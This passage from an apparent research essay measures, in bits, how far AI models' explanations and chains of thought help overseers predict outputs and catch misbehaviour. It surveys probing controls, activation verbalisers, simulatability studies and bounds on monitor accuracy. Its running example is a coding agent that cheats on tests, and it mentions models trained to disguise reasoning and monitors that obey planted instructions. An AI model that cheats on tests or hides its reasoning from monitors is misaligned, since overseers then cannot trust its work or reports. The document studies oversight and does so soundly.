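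The same difficulty arises when a language model explains its behaviour to a copy of itself. The copy may understand the explanation because of what the two models share, and a reader that doesn't share this might learn much less from it.

### Matching the control to the shortcut

Control tasks have nonetheless become accepted practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, recommends that every probing study report them. The experimenter should choose what to randomise based on the shortcut the reader might be taking.

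In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the idea to reasoning. They ran a model on each question twice, once with a chain of thought and once asking for the answer alone. They then copied the model's internal state at each point in the chain into the direct run and recorded whether the model now answered correctly. They used a linear probe to predict from the state alone whether copying it would work. Given one state that worked and one that didn't, the probe ranked the one that worked higher 84% of the time for a Llama model and 80% for a Qwen model, averaged over 25 kinds of task, compared with 50% for guessing.

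The shortcut here is position. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by working out how far along the chain a state came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two altered sets of labels:

- One set gives all states at the same position a single random label. A probe can learn it only by recognising positions. It scored 62% for Llama and 60% for Qwen.
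- The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but nothing else about a state helps. This scored 55% and 53%.

The real probes beat the shuffled version in all 50 combinations of model and task, so they were using more than position. They beat the version with one label per position in 49. The exception was the Qwen probe on a set of questions about causes, where it scored only 52%.

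Explanations offer similar shortcuts. Suppose an agent cheats more often on long tasks and also writes longer explanations for them. An overseer could then predict cheating from an explanation's length without understanding its content. An experimenter could test for this by shuffling explanations among tasks of similar length, which keeps the length clue but removes the link between each explanation's content and what the agent did on that task.

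### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation in words can also raise the number of bits by stating the answer. A model asked where mushrooms keep fresh might answer "the refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. A reader will guess the answer correctly from this explanation, even though it gives no reason for the answer.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use such empty explanations as the baseline. For each question, a program combines the question and the answer into a plain statement b. One reader sees only b, and another sees b together with the explanation r. The score for an answer y is

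REV = log g(y|r,b) − log g′(y|b)

where g and g′ are the probabilities that the two readers give to the answer. A positive score means that the explanation supports the answer with something new, zero means that it adds nothing, and a negative score means that it points elsewhere. On a set of common-sense questions, REV gave empty explanations low scores, while two older measures based on accuracy scored them highly.

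REV's weakness is that b already contains the answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that a reader who has b may have almost no uncertainty left for an explanation to remove. On yes-or-no questions, the REV score was −0.04 for relevant facts that people had collected and 0.15 for a sentence that only stated the answer.

Jiang and colleagues' own measure, RORA, is the one from the previous section that ignores giveaway wording. It works in four steps:

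1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are probably the giveaways, since it is too simple to follow an argument.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that there is a version of the explanation for "yes" and one for "no".
3. A reader trains on all the versions at once, with a penalty if the best way of using the text differs between them. It therefore learns to ignore the rewritten words.
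4. The score is the fall in the reader's log loss compared with a reader who has only the question.

The clearest test added the sentence "The answer is True" or its opposite to the collected facts. This raised the score from 0.12 to 0.67 without the first three steps, but left it at 0.12 with them.

RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last, whereas REV put Flan-T5 first. But the fall in log loss also matched the human order without any correction for giveaways. The correction matters most when some explanations state the answer and others don't.

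A stated answer is a problem for an overseer only if it was already in X. The empty explanation is still a useful comparison, because an experimenter can give the overseer a plain statement of what the agent did, such as "the function returns 5 when given 3", and see whether the agent's reasons add anything to it.

### Readers that answer from the input

A fluent reader can also produce the right answer without the explanation. The best evidence concerns activation verbalisers, language models that describe another model's activations (its internal numbers) in words. Li and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds. Patchscopes inserts the activation for a single word into an ordinary model's prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions from the activations for the whole input.

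A Llama model given only the input text matched LIT's average accuracy of 64%. Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though it gives one answer per layer and is marked correct if any of them is right. LIT did better than the text-only reader on athletes' sports and positions, but worse on which country a dish comes from. The scoring may have favoured the verbalisers, because it covered only the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the text-only reader tended to be wordy.

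Li and colleagues then checked whether activations contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to work this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged 64%. This doesn't prove that LIT reconstructs the text internally, but the test questions can't rule it out.

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the reader has not. Li and colleagues made up people with a country of origin and favourite foods, drinks, music, sports and games, and trained the target model on biographies and interviews about them. They prepared three versions of the facts. These are the accuracies for country of origin:

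| Facts the target model learned | Reader with the question only | LIT with the target's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit each person's name | 36% | 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

LIT seems to have reached 72% by recovering each person's name and guessing a country to match. If it had been extracting what the target model had learned about each person, shuffling the attributes, as in the second row, would have made little difference. When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalisers' answers agreed better with the original facts than with the shuffled ones.

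Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, teaching the invented facts to the reader but not to the target model. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report, but LIT named the right favourite food 45% of the time and scored between 12% and 28% on the other attributes. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

An overseer most needs an explanation when the target model has learned something the reader doesn't expect, such as to plant a security flaw under a hidden condition. A reader that relies on its own knowledge fails in these cases, though it does well when the target is ordinary.

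### The same text from different models

Li and colleagues tested two early methods on fairly small models, and developers of later verbalisers have tried to address the criticism. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains verbalisers on a wider range of questions and tests them on tasks that require information absent from the input text. Barez and colleagues still say that shortcuts such as reconstructing the input are severe and prevalent.

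*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a direct test of these newer verbalisers. The researchers gave a model two versions of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary measurement, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning on both versions. The model's internal state at these phrases should have differed between versions, but the verbaliser gave the same answer about both states in 53 of the 54 cases. In another test, on political topics that the target model had learned to avoid, the verbaliser sometimes revealed more when it was given no activations. It was a retrained copy of the target model and already contained the facts.

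Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some poor results reflect how experimenters scored the answers. In their example, a verbaliser had to detect whether a model's answer was an attempt to please the user. It nearly always said "No", so its accuracy was 50%. But when a random case where "Yes" was correct was compared with a random case where "No" was correct, the verbaliser gave "Yes" a higher probability in the first case 83% of the time. The information had reached the verbaliser, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. This only partly answers the earlier criticism, which was already based in part on the ranking measure. The score on a similar task there was 60%, though from just 20 prompts.

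Stronger evidence comes from holding the text fixed and changing the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses copies of a model that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three copies, each with a different word, received the same text, and a verbaliser trained only on the original model described their activations differently for each copy. Reconstructing the text or drawing on general knowledge can't explain the differences, because the text and the verbaliser's knowledge were the same each time.

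A reader can also lose information that is present. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, verbalisers retrained on a particular concept could no longer name it, usually without showing any doubt. A linear probe could still find the concept inside the retrained verbaliser, so the verbaliser had failed to put it into words. A count of zero bits may therefore be due to the reader.

Sometimes the writer and the reader are trained together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the descriptions carry a lot of information for that reader. But the training target doesn't require the words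 to mean the same thing to a person. To keep the text readable, the researchers start from ordinary summaries and penalise drift.

They also checked whether the ordinary meaning of the words matters. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits and carrots. The researchers changed these to mice and cheese, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's internal state. About half the time, the model switched to a new rhyme, most often "mouse" or "house". So at least some of the information is in the meaning that a person would read. The details are less reliable, and a description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions.

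### Controls for a study of overseers

A study that credits an explanation with helping an overseer needs several comparisons, because each one rules out a different source of bits.

**No explanation.** The overseer predicts from X alone. This controls for what the overseer already knew or could work out from X. Overseers in this group need as much practice and feedback as the others, or the difference between groups will include what the others learned from experience.

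**A shuffled explanation.** The overseer gets X and an explanation that the same target model wrote for another task. The explanation has the usual style, length and vocabulary but is unrelated to this task. If overseers improve as much with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the gain came from something other than the content, such as spending longer on each case or learning how often the model misbehaves. If a feature of the explanations, such as length, offers a shortcut, the experimenter should shuffle them among cases that share that feature.

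However, the shuffled result is a poor baseline to subtract. In the first section's worked example, the overseer's uncertainty was 0.286 bits per task without explanations and 0.176 with them. Suppose the overseer gets shuffled explanations without knowing it, and still takes a suspicious remark to mean a 40% chance of cheating. The true chance is now 5% with or without a remark, and the average log loss rises to 0.382 bits. Against that baseline, the real explanations appear to be worth 0.206 bits, almost double the correct figure of 0.110. The extra 0.096 bits are the harm done by misleading explanations. An overseer who had time to learn that the shuffled remarks meant nothing would return to 0.286 bits.

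**The input alone.** The overseer gets the target model's full input and no explanation. This differs from the comparison without an explanation whenever X is only part of the model's input. For example, a developer may see a one-line task description while the agent works from 10,000 lines of existing code. If the explanation quotes a crucial line, the developer gains bits about the input. To test whether the explanation reveals anything more, the experimenter has to give the overseer the full input and then add the explanation. A person may not have time to read the full input, so an AI overseer suits this comparison better.

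**Another model's explanation.** A different model sees the same input and the same output, and explains why the target model produced it. Any capable writer can point out that two visible tests are easy to satisfy with memorised answers. If the other model's explanation helps just as much, the target model's explanation may contain nothing that only the target could have supplied. Equal scores don't settle this, so the experimenter should give the overseer the other model's explanation, Z′, and then add the target model's own:

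bits specific to the target's explanation = H(Y|X,Z′) − H(Y|X,Z,Z′)

with each term estimated from the overseer's log loss. The comparison is most revealing on inputs where the two models would behave differently, since an explanation based on what models generally do will then point to the wrong behaviour.

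## How much do today's explanations help an observer predict a language model?

Researchers usually use the simulation test described in the second section to measure how much an explanation helps. A predictor, either a person or another model, guesses the target model's answer to a changed version of a question, first without the target's explanation of its original answer and then with it. X is the original question and answer plus the changed question, and O is the target's answer to the changed question.

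Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described simulation as a way to evaluate explanations in 2017. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran such tests with people and found that highlighting the important parts of an input helped little or inconsistently. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2023 to explanations that language models write themselves. They measured predictors' accuracy only with an explanation, so their scores include whatever a predictor could have guessed without one.

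### Twelve topics and no reliable gain

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) automated the test by using GPT-4 as the predictor. Its yes-or-no questions cover twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, harmful requests and self-preservation. The questions come from templates, each a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so the predictor can't rely on finding a near copy among the examples.

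The target models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 was given the ten most similar example questions with the target model's answers, and estimated how likely the target was to answer "yes". It did this with and without explanations of the ten example answers. It was never given an explanation of the answer it had to predict, because that explanation could have revealed the answer. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation: reasons written by the target model, a similar question that the target had answered differently, and two kinds of lists of important words.

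They scored the estimates by KL divergence, which measures the extra log loss a predictor incurs when its probabilities differ from the target model's. The target model's own randomness adds the same amount to the log loss with and without explanations, so any fall in the divergence is a gain in information. For the smaller model, the average divergence was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the larger model, it was 0.08 without them and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the best method gained about 0.014 bits per question. The worst result was on questions about situational awareness, where the larger model's own reasons raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27.

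GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 a vague description of how the formula worked. The divergence fell from 0.54 to 0.30 with this description, and to 0.16 when GPT-4 saw the formula's actual weights. Ten people also made predictions on a sample of the questions, and no kind of explanation clearly helped them overall. The explanations therefore seem to have added little to the ten example answers.

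### Eighteen models explaining themselves

Mayne and colleagues got a more favourable result with newer models. Their 18 target models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven data sets were tables of records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employee turnover and a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh was a set of dilemmas for driverless cars. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each data set and used five other models as predictors.

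In the six tables, each changed question described another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases. An earlier method that edits one feature at a time had produced a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

If A is the predictors' accuracy, the score is

normalised simulatability gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

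This is how much the explanations improved the predictions, as a share of the possible improvement. It is 0% if the explanations made no difference, 100% if they made every prediction correct, and negative if they made the predictions worse.

Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the target model, and the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain, but Gemma 3 4B, another small model, had the highest. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no clear difference.

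A perfect score was impossible because the target models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions to find each model's most common answers. Always predicting these answers would have given a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of about 35% for both.

The average gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on the diabetes records and only 6.0% on the driverless-car dilemmas. Explanations from every Gemma model made predictions about the dilemmas worse, with a normalised gain of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

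### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. The share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2's explanation of the trolley-style dilemma in the second section belongs to this group. The model had cited a principle of not taking active measures, so the predictors expected it to stay on course again after the men and women changed places, but it swerved.

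Sometimes a model's explanation leaves out a factor instead of stating a false principle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It reversed its prediction for a divorced black woman with the same job and education, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Such cases did not form a general pattern of hidden bias. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed than when these traits stayed the same.

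The definition counts every case where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. It also counts cases where the target model's answer changed by chance. The shares therefore overstate how often the explanation caused the mistake.

### From accuracy to bits

Suppose that the target model gives both answers equally often, and that the predictor errs equally often on each. If its accuracy is A and it knows this, the best it can do with its guess alone is to give the guess probability A every time. Its average log loss is then h(A), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability A, and the explanation's value is the fall in this loss:

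bits gained = h(A_without) − h(A_with)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the explanation gives the observer 0.881 − 0.760 = 0.121 bits per decision. The normalised gain is 8/30, or 27%.

The same eight percentage points are worth more when the predictor starts out more accurate:

| Accuracy without and with explanations | Normalised gain | Bits gained per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 58% | 16% | 0.02 |
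| 70%, then 78% | 27% | 0.12 |
| 90%, then 98% | 80% | 0.33 |

A normalised gain can't replace a count in bits either, because the same gain corresponds to a different number of bits depending on the predictor's starting accuracy. A gain of 27% is worth 0.05 bits to a predictor who starts at 50% accuracy, 0.12 bits at 70%, and 0.09 bits at 90%.

Applied to some of the models that Mayne and colleagues tested, the conversion gives:

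| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | Estimated bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 0.18 |

On this estimate, even the best explanations removed less than a fifth of a bit of uncertainty per decision and left about 0.7 bits. The figures are rough because they pool five predictors and seven data sets. The assumption of equally likely answers is also badly wrong for Qwen 3 0.6B, which gave nearly the same answer to every question in a data set.

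### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Mayne and colleagues ran one of the controls from the previous section. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and kept only predictors from outside the families involved. The normalised gains, averaged over three models per family, were:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
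|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's explanation did. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited low pay for someone of her age and education. Both models were then asked about the same employee with more years at the company and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's new answer when they read that model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other's.

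Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The Gemma results support this, because those models write no hidden reasoning before they answer and their own explanations still helped more than another model's. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reading a competent argument for the answer. For the GPT-5 family, where the difference was largest, the model's own explanation gave about 0.025 bits per decision more than another model's.

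This comparison swaps one explanation for the other instead of providing both, so it doesn't measure how much the target model's own explanation would add for an overseer who already had the other.

### Changed wording, and reasons against highlights

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether the result depends on how an experimenter changes the question. They used general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama model. Language models wrote some of the changed questions freely. Others followed rules based on how people interpret language:

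- replace a key term with a related one;
- replace a word such as "all" with "some";
- deny something that the question takes for granted;
- add a relevant fact.

The explanations raised a weaker AI predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The best kind of change also depended on the predictor. Adding a fact left room for a large gain with the weaker predictor, which started at 40.5% accuracy on those questions, but not with the stronger one, which started at 62.7%.

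The AI predictors could decline to guess, and declining probably counted as a mistake, since an accuracy of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is worse than coin tossing. Part of the 30-point gain may therefore come from guessing more often. The 28 people in the study had to guess every time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. The AI predictors were also poor stand-ins for people, since they made the same guess as people only about 60% of the time.

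*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares reasons that models write themselves with feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input mattered. The target models were three small open models that answered questions about a passage, and the changed question was another question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini predicted the answers, and the table gives the rise in how often it matched the target model's answer exactly:

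| Explanation | Gain across the three models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence, quoted in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word, quoted in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent rewriting lost most of the benefit of quoting the sentence, so an explanation that reads better can still be much less useful.

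The large gain from chains of thought comes more from information about the passage than from information about the model. A Llama model's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted that model, and by 18.2 points on average when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models. In one example, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed, and the changed question asked when that office was founded.

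Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking with the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations helped more than their chains of thought. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, over five times the length of the explanations, and may have made the decisive factors hard to pick out. With a patient record, the predictor already has all the facts and needs to know which ones the model weighs most, which a short explanation states directly. When the task is about a passage, it helps to see what the model found in it and what it missed.

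### Why the results differ

The changed questions explain part of the disagreement. The normalised gain fell as Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of changed features from one to three and then to five. Their tables also suit explanations unusually well, because each record has only eight to thirteen features, all visible in the question, and an explanation only has to indicate which ones matter.

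In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a much harder kind of question. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in 1 of 30. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit and judged whether the edit would change the behaviour.

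Explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors in this test. Three tools that read a model's activations didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 either. Two were verbalisers of the kinds described in the previous section, and the third lists which of a large set of learned concepts are active. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. One verbaliser stated the causal connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

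Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. This seems right, since any phrase in a long conversation can cause an odd response, and when the name "max" causes one, the model has no obvious way to detect it.

The measured gain depends just as much on what the predictor has seen before it gets the explanation. In *ALMANACS*, GPT-4 already had ten of the target model's answers to similar questions, while the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study had one. When Mayne and colleagues removed that answer, the ranking of the Qwen models changed, and the smallest now had the largest gain. That model tended to repeat one answer, which predictors could easily learn from an example but had trouble guessing without one.

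The predictors' tendency to overestimate how often the target model changes its answer probably also inflated the gains. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit of explanations, which it is for these predictors. But an overseer could also correct the error by learning how often the target model changes its answer. For Qwen 3 0.6B, always predicting the original answer would probably have beaten the predictors' 65.7%.

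Explanations improve stronger predictors' accuracy less because those predictors are already more accurate without them. With explanations, Qwen 3 32B, the weakest of the five predictors, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The gains are closer when measured in bits, at about 0.15 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.10 for Gemini 3 Flash. Replacing Qwen 3 32B with Gemini 3 Flash, even without explanations, raised accuracy more than giving Qwen 3 32B explanations did.

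A strong predictor may also ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using models that classify texts, for example by a person's profession. They chose the test cases so that the target model was wrong on half. A predictor that always gave the correct class would therefore score 50%. Yet predictors that saw only the class names and the text scored above 70% on several data sets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the target model's mistakes without any information about it.

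Explanations changed few of these guesses. For the class "dentist", one method supplied relevant words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another supplied "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. Predictors scored 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

Instructions may not solve this problem. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which trains models to write more predictive explanations, warns its predictor not to assume that the target model answers correctly. But when Poché and colleagues told predictors to simulate the target model, accuracy generally fell. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" forced predictors to use the explanations, but then the best "explanation" simply revealed which class each label stood for.

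### What accuracy hides about confidence

An explanation can supply a lot of information without changing a predictor's accuracy. Suppose a predictor is 70% sure of every guess and is right 70% of the time. An explanation then settles 40% of the cases and shows that the other 60% are coin tosses. The predictor is still right in 70% of cases (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50), but its average log loss falls from 0.881 bits to 0.600, and it can now tell which cases to check.

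Accuracy can also rise while log loss gets worse. The predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 78% has an average loss of 0.760 bits if it states 78% confidence each time. If a persuasive explanation makes it 99% sure of every guess, its loss is 1.47 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by assigning 50% to each answer. Once its confidence passes about 91%, its loss is higher than it was without the explanation.

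Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong guess adds 1.74 bits of loss at 70% confidence and 6.64 bits at 99%. Raising confidence from 70% to 99% reduces the loss by only 0.50 bits when the guess is right, so the extra loss from one wrong guess cancels the reduction from almost ten correct ones.

Mayne and colleagues recorded the predictors' guesses but not their confidence, so the loss from misleading explanations is unknown and could be large. If predictors were 82% sure of their guesses in the 7.7% of cases where all five were wrong after reading GPT-5.2's explanations, those cases would add 0.19 bits to the average loss per decision. At 99% confidence, they would add 0.51 bits. The difference of 0.32 bits is nearly twice the 0.17 bits that GPT-5.2's explanations appeared to provide.

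A model's stated confidence partly indicates how much its explanation will help an observer predict it. Mayne and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer as high, medium or low. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved prediction accuracy by 16.8 percentage points when its confidence was high, 8.9 when it was medium and 2.9 when it was low. The other proprietary models' explanations also helped more at high confidence than at medium, but the smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

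When Hong and Roth gave participants explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. One participant who had guessed correctly switched to a wrong answer because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

The conversion from accuracy would give a gain of about 0.015 bits from these explanations. The confidence ratings are not probabilities, but we can roughly estimate their effect by treating 1 as 50% confidence and 5 as 100%, with equal steps between. The average confidence then rises from 78% to 92%. If everyone had stated the average, log loss would have risen from 1.06 bits to 1.42, so by this estimate the explanations made people's predictions worse by about 0.37 bits per guess.

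Experimenters can avoid the guesswork by asking predictors for probabilities. *PrimeX* (2025) does this for people's opinions instead of a model's answers. A language model predicts someone's answers to survey questions with and without that person's explanation of an earlier answer. The score is the change in the log probability of the true answers when the explanation is included. It is often negative, because many explanations mislead the model about what the person thinks.

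## Does a higher bit count mean that misbehaviour is easier to catch?

Simulation tests measure what an explanation reveals about a model's answers, O. An overseer who wants to catch cheating needs one fact about those answers, the label Y, and then has to decide which tasks to review.

### The most that the bits allow

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues analyse the case where the explanation Z is a chain of thought and the label Y depends only on the prompt X and the output O. Uplift is how much more accurate the best possible monitor becomes when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt, and they prove that

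0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

with the information in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

The proof starts with how much reading a chain of thought changes the probability that the monitor gives to each label. The monitor's chance of being right can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The average divergence over all prompts and chains of thought is I(Y;Z|X).

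Reasoning that carries no bits about misbehaviour therefore gives no uplift. Reasoning that does carry bits can also give no uplift, as the coding agent from the first section shows. Its explanations carry 0.110 bits per task about cheating, or 0.076 nats, so the bound allows an uplift of 39 percentage points. The actual uplift is zero because the chance of cheating is 40% after a suspicious remark and 1.1% otherwise, so the best guess is always "did not cheat". That guess is right 95% of the time with or without the explanations.

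The bound is loose here, since a monitor that is already right 95% of the time has only five points to gain. An appendix to the same paper gives a tighter limit, based on Fano's inequality. For a yes-or-no label, a monitor with accuracy α needs

I(Y;Z|X) ≥ H(Y|X) − h(α)

where h(α) is the entropy of an event with probability α. With 0.110 bits, no monitor of the coding agent could be more than 97.4% accurate, a gain of 2.4 points. When the monitor starts with a full bit of uncertainty, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.119 bits, 90% takes 0.531 and 99% takes 0.919. The step from 90% to 99% therefore costs almost as many bits as the step from 70% to 90%. These are minimums, and an explanation can carry more bits than this without reaching the accuracy.

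### Bits about the output that catch nothing

The first section gave the relation between bits about the output and bits about misbehaviour:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

Anwar and colleagues prove this by counting what the reasoning reveals about O and Y together in two orders. Counting Y first gives the right-hand side. Counting O first gives the left-hand side alone, because the reasoning adds nothing about Y for someone who already knows the prompt and the output. Since neither term on the right can be negative, there can be uplift only if the reasoning gives some bits about the output. But if all of those bits are in the second term, the uplift is zero however many there are.

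Bit count is an especially poor guide to how easily an overseer can catch misbehaviour when the misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1% of tasks. It also chooses between two harmless answer formats, each equally likely whether or not it does the dangerous thing, and its outputs differ in no other way. An explanation that identifies every dangerous output without false alarms carries 0.081 bits per task, which is all the uncertainty there is about a 1% event. An explanation that reveals only the format carries 1 bit per task but doesn't help the overseer tell which outputs are dangerous.

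Ranking these two explanations by bits about the output would put the useless one first, because it carries twelve times as many. An explanation that combined both would carry 1.081 bits, and removing the warning would lower that by only about 7%.

### How a real monitor falls short

A real monitor can mispredict the output (the information gap) or misjudge it (elicitation error). To measure these errors, Anwar and colleagues write π(O|X,Z) for the model's true probabilities and q(O|X,Z) for the monitor's estimate of them. They write g(Y|X,O) for the correct judgement of an output and v(Y|X,O) for the monitor's judgement. Then

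information gap = average KL( π(O|X,Z) ‖ q(O|X,Z) )

elicitation error = average KL( g(Y|X,O) ‖ v(Y|X,O) )

and the accuracy that the monitor loses, compared with the ideal one, is at most the square root of twice their sum.

A monitor that reads "only needs to handle the listed cases" and still predicts a general solution has an information gap. If it correctly predicts a lookup table but classifies that as acceptable, the problem is elicitation error. Developers can narrow the information gap by choosing a monitor that predicts the target model better, or by training the monitor on examples of the target's reasoning and outputs. They can reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, letting it reason for longer or improving its instructions.

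A copy of the target model has no information gap, because it predicts the outputs with the same probabilities as the target. This fits an earlier finding by Asa Cooper Stickland and Tomek Korbak that a model trained to disguise its reasoning is its own best monitor. The copy can still make elicitation errors, such as accepting a misleading justification or obeying an instruction planted in the text it reads.

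An ideal monitor that reads the output is always at least as accurate as an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning. A real monitor can be more accurate when it reads the reasoning instead, because the reasoning may plainly state a shortcut that is hard to spot in the code.

### What a review costs

An overseer can review the code instead of guessing whether the coding agent cheated. Suppose that a review always reveals cheating, and that missing a cheat is 20 times as bad as having to do a review. Reviewing a task is then worthwhile whenever the chance of cheating is above 1/20, or 5%.

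Without explanations, every task has a 5% chance of cheating, so it makes no difference whether the overseer reviews everything or nothing. Both cost 1.0 per task on average. With explanations, the overseer reviews the 10% of tasks that have a suspicious remark and accepts the rest. This finds 80% of the cheats, and the expected cost is

0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.3 per task.

The explanations that didn't improve accuracy still reduced the harm from false alarms and missed cheats by 70%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it weights both errors equally, so a monitor that maximizes accuracy never flags a task with less than a 50% chance of cheating.

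Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations blocked and the share of honest cases approved, does reflect this. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) uses it to separate what no monitor could detect from what a particular monitor could detect but doesn't. For the coding agent, a monitor that blocks every task with a remark has a balanced accuracy of 87%, the highest any monitor could reach using the remarks. A monitor that approves everything scores 50%, 37 points below that maximum, although its ordinary accuracy is 95%.

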